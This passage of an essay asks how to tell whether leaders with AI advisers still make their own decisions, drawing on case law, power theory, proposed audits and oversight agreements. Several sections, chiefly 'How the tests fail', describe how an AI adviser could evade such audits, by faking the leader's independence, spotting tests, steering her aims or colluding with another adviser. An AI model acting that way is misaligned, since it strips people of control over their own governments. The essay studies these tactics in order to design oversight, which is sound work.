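Gould's companies argued that they were resident wherever their boards met, even if the boards only rubber-stamped his decisions. The High Court rejected this, relying partly on *Esquire Nominees*, a 1970s case about a Norfolk Island company whose directors had followed detailed advice from accountants on the Australian mainland. The judge in that case found that the directors were still in control, based on his belief that they would have refused to do anything they considered "improper or inadvisable" rather than on a record of actual refusals. The High Court added that directors have given up their power if they would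 carry out instructions whether or not they thought them good for the company.

The Samoan bank also argued that its deals were so simple and so plainly in its interest that its directors didn't need to think about them. The court answered that the bank had traded and lent for years, that each transaction required many decisions, and that Gould had made them all. It read *Wood v Holden* as a case in which the board had actually considered the proposal. The court said that if the English judges meant a board could control a company without considering the proposals put to it, Australian judges should not follow them.

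### Officials who act on someone else's orders

Administrative law has a stricter rule for public officials. If Parliament gives a minister the power to decide something, the minister can't let someone else decide it. In *Lavender v Minister of Housing and Local Government* (1970), a company wanted to dig for gravel on good farmland near Walton-on-Thames. The housing minister refused permission, explaining that his policy was to keep such land closed to mining unless the agriculture minister had no objection. The judge struck down the refusal because the agriculture minister had in effect made the decision.

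The housing minister was free to consult his colleague, give his view great weight, and even agree with him every time, as long as he was willing to consider an exception. His mistake was to make his colleague's consent a condition, and he had put that condition in writing. A minister who followed the same rule without stating it and signed a page of plausible reasons would be much harder to catch, and an AI adviser can write that page in seconds.

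### When a credit score is itself a decision

The ruling closest to AI advice is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a poor assessment of her. SCHUFA told her roughly how it calculated scores but kept the details secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

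EU data protection law generally gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. The court held that producing a score is such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The judges also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

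MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case. Lawyers also found the phrase "draws strongly" unclear. Mondaq's *With reference to the judgment of the Court of Justice* argues that a decision with relevant human intervention isn't automated at all, but this doesn't settle how much a bank clerk has to do for the intervention to count. The finding about low scores also covers only refusals. Banks may well have used their own judgment about applicants with good scores, in which case the agency had something like a veto.

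In 2025 the court decided a similar case about an Austrian woman who couldn't get a mobile phone contract because the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. It held that she was entitled to the relevant information about how the system had used her data, according to Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access*. The firm could not refuse just by calling its algorithm a trade secret, because a court or regulator would have to weigh the secret against her rights. PwC Legal links SCHUFA's 2026 reform of its scores to both judgments. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, argues that companies can meet their duty of transparency only with explainable AI systems.

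### Does agreeing every time count as deciding?

Historians and judges weigh the same kinds of evidence quite differently:

| | Leader's information | Capacity to refuse | Actual refusals | Outsider's power to dismiss the leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Historians of India and Japan** | Important, especially control of letters | Judged by what followed resistance | Strong evidence | Strong evidence |
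| **Shadow directors** | Not required | Its absence is enough, but not required | Frequent refusals count against the claim | Not required |
| **Tax residence, England** | Very little needed | Essential | Not required | Little discussed |
| **Tax residence, Australia** | Enough to consider the company's interests | Essential, with the will to use it | Not required | Relevant but not decisive |
| **Acting under dictation** | Enough to consider the case | Essential | Not required | Not required |
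| **Credit scores** | The lender's ignorance is a reason to cover the score | Not examined | Their rarity is central | Not relevant |

The table leaves out time spent deciding because none of the judges in these cases set a minimum. A director who signs within an hour may still have made the decision, although a short time makes it harder to believe that anyone considered the matter.

Courts disagree partly because their rules serve different purposes. Judges in shadow director cases decide who should share responsibility, while those in tax cases decide where a company is resident. In *Lavender* the issue was whether a decision could stand, and in the SCHUFA case it was who had to answer to the person affected. TaxationWeb's *Company residence central management and control* asks whether *Wood v Holden* implicitly overturned *Deverell*. *Wood v Holden* didn't need to, because a board can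 make its own decisions even when an outsider has real influence over them.

The rules differ most about a leader who reads every recommendation, understands it and always agrees. Under the English tax cases, she is clearly deciding. Under the Australian test, she is deciding if she would refuse a proposal she thought bad, and under *Lavender*, if she keeps an open mind. Under *Deverell*, her adviser could share responsibility for her decisions even if they were real. By the reasoning in the SCHUFA case, the recommendation itself could count as the decision, because the test is how strongly she relies on it, not how well she understands it.

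The Australian test comes closest to separating a front from a leader with a good adviser, because it distinguishes agreeing from obeying. Counting refusals, as in the SCHUFA case, would classify a prime minister who accepts 98 good recommendations out of 100 as a front, while the English approach would classify almost anyone who thinks before signing as a real leader. But the Australian test covers only a leader's willingness to refuse. The directors on Norfolk Island could probably recognise an improper instruction, because they ran trusts for a living. The prime minister would also refuse a river treaty that she thought was bad for her country, but she might not be able to tell that a treaty was bad.

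## How could one tell whether a faction's leaders still decide anything?

The best way to tell is to change something and see whether the decisions change too. If the faction would do the same things even if its leader had quite different aims and judgment, she isn't deciding them. This idea suggests several tests. For example, the leader could write down what she would do before she sees her adviser's recommendation, or someone could slip errors into the recommendation to see if she notices. All of the tests can fail, and most need her cooperation, so outsiders can learn much less than insiders. The tests borrow from experiments on advice and from political scientists' work on power between people. No one seems to have published results from using them on a government with an AI adviser.

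### What has to depend on what

The political scientist Jack Nagel defined influence in 1975 as "a causal relation" between what someone wants and what happens. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür 2008) uses this definition to study lobbying. Under it, a leader who gets what she wants has influence only if her wanting it helped cause it. *Power and luck* (2012) discusses Brian Barry's distinction between the power to change an outcome and the luck of getting the outcome one wanted anyway. A prime minister whose adviser happens to favour the same treaty as she does is lucky. She has power over the treaty only if she would have got a different one had she wanted it.

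Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957) measures a person's power by how much their action changes the probability that others will do something. If the US Senate has a 40 per cent chance of raising taxes when the president appeals for a tax rise on television, and a 10 per cent chance when he doesn't, the appeal gives him power of 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 over that vote. Dahl also imagines standing on a street corner and commanding every driver to keep to the right. They all do, but they would have done so without him, so his power is zero. A leader who approves what would have happened anyway is in the same position.

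Both the leader's aims and her judgment should affect what a faction does. A government with a loyal adviser could do well on a test of whether the leader's aims matter and badly on a test of whether her judgment does. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human agency on a scale from 0 to 1, but say the scale is only shorthand and nobody has calibrated it.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

Suppose two leaders each receive 100 recommendations from their advisers and accept 95. Before seeing each recommendation, both write down what they would do. Their notes show that they are in very different positions.

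| | First leader | Second leader |
|---|---|---|
| Already agreed with the adviser | 90 | 40 |
| Disagreed, then yielded | 5 | 55 |
| Disagreed and held out | 5 | 5 |
| Share of disagreements in which she yielded | 50% | 92% |

The first leader mostly wanted what her adviser recommended, and when she didn't, she followed her own view half the time. The second gave up her own view in more than half of all her decisions. The two accepted their advisers' recommendations equally often, so their difference in independence would not show up in acceptance rates alone.

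Even the second leader may be choosing sensibly. If she is new to the job and her adviser is excellent, she should change her mind often. The figures measure how much her decisions changed after she saw the advice, but not whether she had a good reason to change them.

Agreement is also hard to interpret because of what Dahl calls the problem of the chameleon. He imagines a senator who guesses how the majority will vote and always votes that way. The senator wins every vote and looks like the most powerful person in the chamber, but has no influence. An adviser that guesses what its leader wants and recommends it would have every recommendation accepted without deciding anything. A leader could be a chameleon too, if she has learned to guess what her adviser will recommend and wants to look as if she thought of it first.

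A leader can also have influence without refusing anything. Nagel (1968) objected in *Some questions about the concept of power* that Dahl's conditions leave out influence through anticipated reactions and through manipulated information. If an adviser avoids proposals that the prime minister would reject, a record of refusals won't show her power. An adviser that influences her by controlling her information may never have to argue with her.

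### Testing the leader's judgment

A *sealed judgment* is a leader's own decision, recorded before she sees the adviser's recommendation. To run the test, an official whom the adviser can't influence picks some of the coming month's decisions at random. The leader gets the basic facts from a source other than the adviser, writes down what she would do and how sure she is, and hands over the note. She then reads the recommendation and makes the final decision. An auditor later compares that decision with the note. Kahn and colleagues had the West Point cadets answer in the same order, first alone and then with advice.

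The test needs a lot of decisions. The first leader yielded in 5 of 10 disagreements, so her true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent. If she recorded 400 decisions and yielded in 20 of 40 disagreements, the range would narrow to about 34 to 66 per cent, but few heads of government would write 400 notes. The result may also go out of date. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits.

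Sealed judgments also fail to detect anything that influenced the leader before she wrote them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) points out that a system can shape a person's judgment by redistributing their attention and confidence. If two years of briefings have taught the prime minister to think about rivers in terms of megawatts, her sealed note will reflect that.

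A small team can test whether a leader would catch a bad recommendation by putting an error in a real one, such as a flood forecast that leaves out the wettest years, and sending it to her with the rest of her papers. If she approves it, the team stops the decision before it takes effect and tells her. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a similar measure for companies that let AI agents do their research, namely the share of deliberately flawed proposals that people override.

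If she catches none of ten errors, her true detection rate may still be well above zero. Someone who catches each error with probability *d* misses all ten with probability (1 − *d*)¹⁰, which is 5 per cent when *d* is about 0.26. So at 95 per cent confidence, her true rate could be as high as 26 per cent. If she missed all of 30 errors, that limit would fall to about 10 per cent, and if she missed all of 60, to about 5 per cent.

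How much the team can infer from ten misses also depends on how hard the errors were to catch. If a careful leader would catch half of them, she would miss all ten less than once in a thousand tries. If the errors were so subtle that she would catch only a tenth, she would miss all ten about 35 per cent of the time. A careless leader who catches a twentieth would do so about 60 per cent of the time, so the result would barely distinguish the two. The team therefore needs to try the same errors on independent experts first. It also needs to count how many sound recommendations the leader being tested rejects, since a leader who rejects everything will catch every error.

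Planted errors work best for testing whether a leader catches mistakes of fact. They are of little use for testing whether she would notice that an accurate treaty serves the wrong people, because the testers would have to know what she wants in order to plant that kind of error.

The easiest test is to ask a leader to explain a decision, such as signing a treaty, without notes, staff or the AI adviser. A well-informed critic asks why she chose those terms, which alternatives she rejected, and what would have changed her mind. The last question is the most useful, because a leader who has only memorised a summary will probably struggle with it, and her answer could reveal that she never understood the treaty.

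A leader who explains a decision well didn't necessarily make it. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph. Most of the time people didn't notice, and they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Politicians are also practised at explaining decisions, including those their party made for them. Conversely, a leader who sensibly leaves hydrology to a loyal adviser might explain a decision about water badly even though her government still pursues exactly what she wants.

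### Testing whether the plan follows the leader's aims

An auditor can test whether the adviser's plan depends on what the leader wants by changing the leader's stated aim. The auditor gives twenty copies of the adviser the same files, but tells ten that the prime minister cares most about exporting electricity and ten that she cares most about the farmers downstream, then compares the plans.

Suppose nine of the ten farmers-first plans guarantee water in the dry months, but only two of the ten exports-first plans do. On Dahl's measure, the instruction has a power of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 over that guarantee. If six plans of each kind included it, the power would be zero. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls a similar condition "tracking", meaning that the system's behaviour responds to the human's reasons.

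The auditor should also look for anything that stays the same in every plan. If all twenty plans extend the adviser's own contract by ten years, that clause doesn't depend on what the prime minister said she wanted. There may be an innocent reason, such as the cost of switching systems, but the clause deserves an explanation.

This test can distinguish Barry's lucky leader from a powerful one, because an adviser that just happens to share her aims will keep recommending the same treaty after she changes them. But the test only checks whether the advice follows her stated aims. It doesn't measure her judgment, so a leader who signs everything a loyal adviser gives her would do very well on it.

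Replacing the adviser tests whether the prime minister would have signed different terms if her adviser had recommended them. Two advisers from different companies work from the same facts and the same statement of her aims, and a coin toss decides whose recommendation she sees. After many decisions, an auditor reviews the cases where the advisers disagreed. If she signed whichever recommendation she saw, the coin toss determined which terms she accepted.

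Sometimes this wouldn't matter, because two treaties can be about equally good for her. The test also can't reveal a bias that both advisers share, such as one towards bigger dams.

The faction can also stop using the adviser for a while, on one subject or across the whole government. Officials note which decisions stall, how long the rest take and whether they differ from the usual decisions. This mainly tests whether leaders could go back to making the decisions themselves. The Polish colonoscopy study is a medical version of this test.

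Taking the adviser away for a fortnight is probably too short a test, since leaders can keep following plans it wrote the month before. Slow or poor decisions without it don't prove that the leaders had stopped deciding, because a surgeon would also do worse without her instruments. It is more worrying if they don't know what they want to do than if they don't know how to do it.

### When the leader changes and the adviser stays

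If a faction's leaders still decide anything, a new leader with different aims should change what the faction does. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, measured this kind of effect for whole countries, using economic growth. Because the economy affects who stays in office, they couldn't simply compare growth under different leaders. They instead studied 57 national leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the timing of these deaths was unrelated to the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after.

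Growth changed more than usual around the deaths. In China it averaged 1.7 per cent a year under Mao and 5.9 per cent afterwards. Some countries did better and others worse, so the average change across all 57 cases was almost zero. Jones and Olken therefore measured the size of the changes instead of their direction. The variance was 31 per cent higher than in ordinary years. They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. When they shifted the dates back by five or six years as a check, the effect disappeared.

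The same comparison could work for a faction that changes its leader but keeps its adviser. Suppose the share of a ministry's budget spent on irrigation moves by 2 percentage points in an ordinary year. If it still moves by only 2 points when a new minister arrives, but by 9 when the ministry changes its AI adviser, the adviser seems to matter more than the minister. If it moves by 9 points with a new minister and 2 with a new adviser, the adviser is probably carrying out whatever the current minister wants.

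A single ministry provides little evidence. In ten years of records, the largest shift would fall in the year of the handover by chance one time in ten. The same coincidence would occur in all three of three unconnected ministries only one time in a thousand. The World Bank paper *Leader Value Added* similarly points out that Jones and Olken's result shows that leaders matter in general but provides little evidence about any particular leader.

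Finding no change is even harder to interpret. Jones and Olken found that autocrats, especially those without parties or a legislature to restrain them, had large effects on economic growth, but they detected no effect for democratic leaders. AI advisers can't explain that result, because those leaders had none. Courts, parliaments and coalition partners may have limited what the leaders could do, and growth may have been the wrong thing to measure. An investigator would need to compare the faction with its own record from before it had the adviser, or with similar factions that never got one.

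Jones and Olken also note that their test can miss leaders' influence if each successor resembles the last. Two ministers from the same wing of a party may freely make the same choices. But successors may also be alike because the adviser briefs every candidate or helps the party pick them. An investigator should therefore give more weight to handovers between people who disagreed in public before either took office.

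### The tests compared

| Test | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Sealed judgments** | How often the leader gives up her own view | Influence on her view before she writes it down |
| **Planted errors** | Whether she would notice a bad recommendation | Advice that is accurate but serves other aims |
| **Unaided explanation** | Decisions she doesn't understand | Good explanations of choices she didn't make |
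| **Reversing a stated aim** | Plans, or parts of plans, that ignore what she wants | Whether the aim is really hers, and whether she judges anything |
| **Replacing the adviser** | A leader who signs whatever she gets | Biases that both advisers share |
| **Replacing the leader** | Policies that stay the same whoever is in charge | Leaders who are alike, or whom other institutions restrain |
| **A period without the adviser** | Lost skills and decisions nobody else can make | Whether she decides when the adviser is there |

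Using several tests helps because they miss different things. If the second leader, who yielded in 92 per cent of her disagreements, also caught eight of ten planted errors and rejected few sound proposals, she was probably yielding to good arguments. If she caught none of the errors, she was probably yielding whether or not the arguments were good.

### What insiders, the public and rivals can observe

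People inside the faction can run every test in the table, and they also have drafts, access logs and the dates when each person first took a position. Dahl describes a company president whose officials obey every new policy at once, but the head of sales proposed each of those policies to him first. A record of who said what and when would show this, although the head of sales might have proposed only what he knew the president wanted.

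AI companies probably have the best records of this kind. According to Pistillo and colleagues, Anthropic's automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of its AI agents' work each week, and staff review about 50 of them. The company also reports that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still make its major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Like acceptance rates, these figures don't show whether those decisions would change if the people making them had different aims. Companies also publish such figures voluntarily, and each uses its own measures.

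The public sees mostly what leaders choose to show. In the South Korean dispute, according to 박, President Lee's office pointed out that he had made his argument in Cabinet before he posted Gemini's answer. This is the closest a real leader has come to providing a sealed judgment. Anyone can check the date, and the order of events makes it unlikely that the posted answer gave him the idea.

It is still weak evidence, because it doesn't rule out that Lee or his staff had consulted an AI system even earlier. It also concerns one dispute about his own powers, a subject on which a president is most likely to already have a view. His office chose the example while defending him, and nobody outside his office can pick ten of his other decisions at random to check. The public knows even less about how President Trump uses AI.

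During the dispute, the journalist Lee Jung-woo asked the AI ethics researcher Joanna Bryson how people could tell whether a president was still in control or just endorsing a machine's conclusions. She replied that "there's no simple way to surveil for good use" (Bryson 2026, *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*). She argued that the more powerful a person is, the more they need a network of people who hold that power to account. She also thinks leaders should always say where their knowledge comes from so that others can check it, but she warned that a chatbot may not have based its answer on the sources it cites.

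Research on lobbying supports her doubt about simple methods. Dür found serious faults in all three common ways of measuring lobbyists' influence. Researchers can trace a decision step by step, but the key conversation may have happened in private. They can ask people who had influence, but lobby groups often claim success while officials deny that anyone swayed them. They can also compare the outcome with what each group wanted, but this risks mistaking luck for influence. Dür still thinks combining methods can produce useful estimates. With AI advisers, a vendor might likewise exaggerate its product's influence, and its customers would have good reason to deny it.

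A rival faction can use some methods that the public can't. The neighbouring government could make the same offer twice, once through the prime minister's adviser and once in person at a summit, and compare the answers. It could watch whether her negotiating position changes after an election. If her adviser is a commercial product, it could buy the same one, give it the public facts and use it to predict her decisions. If the copy predicts them much better than her speeches do, her government may be a front for the adviser.

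None of this would be conclusive. The copy lacks her private instructions, and two good negotiators often make the same move for the same reasons. She might also want to look more dependent than she is, because a negotiator who can't give way often gets better terms. And the neighbour's leaders would have to interpret the results, quite possibly with help from their own adviser.

### How the tests fail

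An adviser that can predict its leader's choices can also manipulate her test results. Suppose it cares about 15 decisions on which she disagrees, and persuades her to yield on all of them. If these are her only disagreements, comparing her sealed judgments with her final decisions will show that she yields every time. To hide this, the adviser also recommends against her wishes on ten matters it doesn't care about, where it expects her to stand firm. She has then yielded in 15 of 25 disagreements, or 60 per cent, and looks about as independent as the first leader. An auditor might notice that she stood firm only on minor matters, but would have to examine the decisions as well as the percentages.

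Advisers may also recognise tests. Pistillo and colleagues write that AI models are getting better at telling when someone is evaluating them, and that they change their behaviour accordingly. Standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish models in ordinary use from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned. An adviser with hidden aims could follow a reversed instruction in an obvious exercise but ignore a real one. It could also quietly warn the leader about the planted errors, which would make her look vigilant. The team can add the errors after the adviser has finished with the document, but that doesn't help if the adviser also screens what she reads.

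Leaders have reasons to cheat too. A prime minister who fears looking like a puppet could ask her adviser what it will recommend before writing her sealed judgment, or get an aide to ask. She could also make her notes vague enough to fit any outcome. The researchers in the West Point experiment controlled when each cadet saw the advice, but nobody has that control over a head of government, and the officials who run the tests may owe her their jobs. A leader is therefore much easier to test if she wants to know the result than if she only wants to prove her independence to others.

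The hardest case is a leader whose aims came from the adviser, because most of these tests would show her to be firmly in charge. She may disagree with it over details, catch planted errors, explain the treaty fluently and reject a rival system's advice because it neglects electricity exports. The adviser would obey if she told it to put the farmers first, but she no longer wants to give that order.

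A leader's old speeches and letters can show whether her priorities have changed, but not why. A successor who hadn't received the AI adviser's briefings might show what she would have wanted without them. An experiment could provide better evidence. A government with twenty new junior ministers could randomly assign one AI adviser to ten of them and a different one to the other ten, and ask all twenty about their priorities before they start and again a year later. If only the first ten had moved towards exports, their adviser would probably be the reason. Someone would still have to read the briefings to find out whether the adviser had manipulated the ministers or simply informed them, for example about a hospital that loses power forty nights a year.

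## What would keep leaders deciding, and what would it cost them?

Leaders would probably keep deciding the matters they care about most if they formed a view before hearing the adviser's, employed people who can work without it, and accepted slower decisions. These measures are a small disadvantage when a decision can wait and a large one when a rival is moving faster. Researchers have tested some of them in office tasks and medical judgments, with mixed results, but apparently not with heads of government. Existing laws and agreements mostly require a human to be involved, which a leader can often satisfy by signing whatever they are given.

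### Thinking before seeing the advice

Sealed judgments can test a leader, but writing them routinely might also help her. Designers call this kind of step a *cognitive forcing function*, meaning that it makes people think before they can continue. Designers can also do this by delaying the advice or by asking people questions about it before they can accept it.

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reports that in earlier trials, committing to a judgment before seeing the AI's advice reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. Across five studies with 731 people, explanations helped only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. But in a study of 373 people judging whether psychiatric patients might become violent, three measures meant to force careful thought failed, particularly with people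 who don't much enjoy hard thinking.

Most such trials involve a single answer, while a treaty is a long plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In mid-2025 they gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a draft from an AI system, and planted an error in three of the plans. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan's steps. Another had to say how the result would differ if a key step changed. A third did both exercises, and a fourth did neither.

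People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty plans, and the what-if group accepted the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed reliably from people who had no exercise. When the researchers adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions group was less likely than the group with no exercise to judge the work correctly. The paper's summary nonetheless presents the assumptions group's result as a success. Participants thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a leader's own impression may be a poor guide to which exercise works.

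The steps that keep leaders deciding would mostly irritate them. In an earlier trial that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the steps that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating. Unlike the volunteers, a prime minister can tell her staff to switch such steps off.

### Second opinions, staff and a way out

A leader who adds a second adviser from an independent developer can spend her time on the decisions where the two disagree. If each adviser is wrong on 10 decisions in 100 and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on only 1. They disagree on 18, and someone has to settle those. If half of each adviser's mistakes have a common cause, such as similar training data, both are wrong on just over 5.

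Bryson does something similar in her academic work. When the answer isn't obvious, she tries several independent models, preferably from different countries. This habit is sensible, but it isn't a trial, and it would burden a government more than it does her. The government would have to pay two suppliers, find time for the 18 disputes and show its plans to a second company, possibly a foreign one. The two advisers might also collude if they can communicate.

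Human staff who can plan unaided could settle those disputes without asking a third system, but they need practice. In 2013 the US aviation regulator urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of the autopilot could weaken their skills. A foreign ministry could have its staff run one negotiation in ten without the adviser. If they got terms 10 per cent worse than the adviser would have, the government would lose about 1 per cent across all its negotiations and would also have to pay the staff. Nobody knows whether one in ten is enough to prevent a decline in skill like the one in the Polish colonoscopy study.

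Direct contact with a rival's leaders is easier. The prime minister could find out in one telephone call whether her neighbour really refuses an export share of 40 per cent. But leaders sometimes give away things in conversation that a trained negotiator would hold back. A direct line also weakens an agent whose strength is that it can't give way, because the other side can appeal to the agent's boss. The prime minister also learns less from the call if both leaders read out questions that their advisers wrote.

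A fixed waiting period, say 72 hours between a recommendation and a signature, gives staff and opponents time to object and makes false urgency less useful to an adviser. The evidence is thin, since the delays in laboratory trials last seconds rather than days. The wait achieves nothing if nobody uses it, and an adviser could force the leader to waive the rule by presenting its proposal 70 hours before a deadline. A government therefore needs to count its emergency exceptions and ask who caused each emergency.

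Replacing an adviser takes preparation too. Since January 2025, EU law has required financial firms to have plans for leaving technology suppliers that support their critical functions. A government could go further and run one ministry on a standby system for a week every year. It would have to pay for two systems, but officials would find out which records only the old one can read. They would also need reason to trust the new one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report* that safety tests before release have become less reliable.

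### Reserving five decisions in a hundred

A leader who can't check everything could reserve a short list of decisions for people. Suppose a government makes 100 decisions a week. Each one earns points for the prime minister if it goes the way she would want when fully informed, and nothing if it doesn't. The five largest are worth 20 points each, and the other 95 are worth 1 point each. Her AI adviser makes the choice she would want 90 per cent of the time.

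If she reserves nothing, she can expect 90 points from the large decisions and 85.5 from the small ones, or 175.5 in all. If she spends a day on each large decision and catches half of the adviser's mistakes, she can expect 95 points from the large ones and 180.5 in all, a gain of 5 points that takes her entire working week.

She gains much more if the adviser's aims differ from hers mainly on large questions. If it makes the choice she would want on only half of those questions, the same work raises the value of the decisions on them from 50 points to 75. Reserving decisions for herself therefore partly protects her against an adviser that is reliable on small matters but not large ones.

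Delay reduces these gains. If all five decisions arrive on Monday morning and she finishes one a day, they wait a total of 15 days. Her 5-point gain disappears if each day of waiting loses a third of a point, or just under 2 per cent of what a large decision is worth. A treaty meant to last twenty years loses about 0.01 per cent of its value with each day's delay, but a response to a cyberattack could lose most of its value in an hour.

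A rival government that reserves nothing can act on all 100 decisions the same day. Suppose that one of her reserved decisions each month is a race, such as a contract for scarce turbines worth 20 points to whoever signs first. She would win half of these races if she were as fast as her rival, but now she loses them all, so she loses an average of 10 points a month. Reserving decisions otherwise gains her 20 points in four weeks, so it is still worthwhile with one race a month, but not with three. Her rival also has five free days a week, which he might spend visiting allies or resting.

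The list could also fail without anyone breaking it. Suppose the treaty is one of the five reserved decisions, and the country already exports 35 per cent of the river's electricity. At that level, as in the earlier example, the prime minister would refuse any share above 45. During the week the adviser handles a dozen small matters, including letting two export contracts lapse, postponing repairs to a power line, and picking the engineers who will brief her. By Friday, refusing the treaty would leave the country exporting only 10 per cent, and her limit has risen to 70. She spends the whole day on the treaty and makes a real choice, but the adviser has already changed her options.

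The adviser could instead split one large decision into twenty small ones, none of which qualifies for the list. If it also sorts the decisions, it can label the ones that matter to its goals as routine.

Some defences take fairly little effort. A human official can keep the list of reserved decisions, define it by subject instead of size, and treat linked decisions as one. Staff can also check some of the other 95 decisions at random. If 12 of them belong to the adviser's plan, checking five gives an even chance of picking at least one. Staff might not recognise it, though, because a postponed repair looks ordinary. It would help more to ask, for each reserved decision, what will happen if the leader refuses and which recent decisions led to that.

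### Laws that require human oversight

Many governments have tried to protect human decisions by law. Ben Green, who studies algorithms at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He argues that the evidence suggests people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. He also argues that the policies give governments an excuse to adopt faulty algorithms, since a human is supposedly there to catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

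Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification before the agency could go ahead. This process would be slow, and even harder to apply to secret diplomacy. It also depends on trials, and the ones described above would give a foreign ministry little evidence that its oversight works.

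Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the best-known law of this type, requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, watch for their own automation bias, disregard or reverse its recommendations, and stop it. For some uses of remote biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

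Green wrote before the EU settled the final text, but his criticism still applies to much of it. A person can know about automation bias and still have it. The two-person rule is stronger because it requires someone to act, though two hurried people may make the same mistake.

These duties have not yet taken effect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments published in July moved the date for the main list of high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems built into products already covered by EU safety rules follow on 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the December date are mostly exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

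Even then, the Act may not reach the prime minister's adviser. The main list covers uses such as hiring, credit, policing and border control, but not advice on treaties. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

In military debates, the usual demand is for *meaningful human control*, a phrase the British campaign group Article 36 popularised in 2013. Governments have never agreed on a definition. Supporters generally want a weapon its user can predict, a commander who knows enough about the target and surroundings, time to judge and intervene, and someone accountable for the result. The standard in American policy is instead "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which leaves more room to decide what is appropriate.

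By October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that calls for training to reduce automation bias. A draft from a UN group on autonomous weapons calls for states to take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. These standards concern people who use weapons, so a president could satisfy all of them while an AI adviser decided whether the country went to war.

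### What the United States and China have agreed

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" (White House, *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping*, 2024). Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the two countries had made this statement for the first time (White House, *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary echoed the statement.

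The statement rules out a machine that launches by itself, but it doesn't mention advice. An American president might have ten minutes or less to respond to a warning of incoming missiles. If an AI system has judged the warning and ranked the options, a president who approves the first one has kept control in the statement's sense, but may have decided very little.

Presidents Xi and Trump went somewhat further in September 2026. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) quotes the Chinese account of their meeting, which affirmed that "AI must be kept under human control". The two governments also agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody has said which incidents would qualify. The governments also plan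 to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That covers far more than nuclear weapons, but it is one official's account in a television interview, and "involved" is vague. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

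Lonergan describes the September steps as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary, and notes that they include no means of enforcement or verification. They may still be useful, because a channel between officials lets each government hear from the other without going through an AI adviser, as long as people staff both ends.

### What a mutual rule would need

A faction that slows down alone may lose ground to rivals that don't. If those rivals are fronts for their AI advisers, its restraint also means that people decide fewer contests. A rule that binds both sides could prevent this, but each side would have to check that the other was following it.

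Nobody can inspect a leader's thinking, so the rule has to rely on what inspectors can see. The two governments would need to agree on which decisions it covers and how long each must wait. Inspectors would need to interview staff and watch them work with the adviser switched off. The waiting period is the easiest part to check, because each government can time the other's replies, but a system could decide in a second and hold its answer for three days.

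Records would help a little more. On the day a leader writes a sealed judgment, her government could publish a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that doesn't reveal the text but would no longer match if anyone altered it. Inspectors could later check a few randomly chosen judgments against the codes. This would prove when each judgment was written, but not that the leader wrote it or that she hadn't already asked her adviser.

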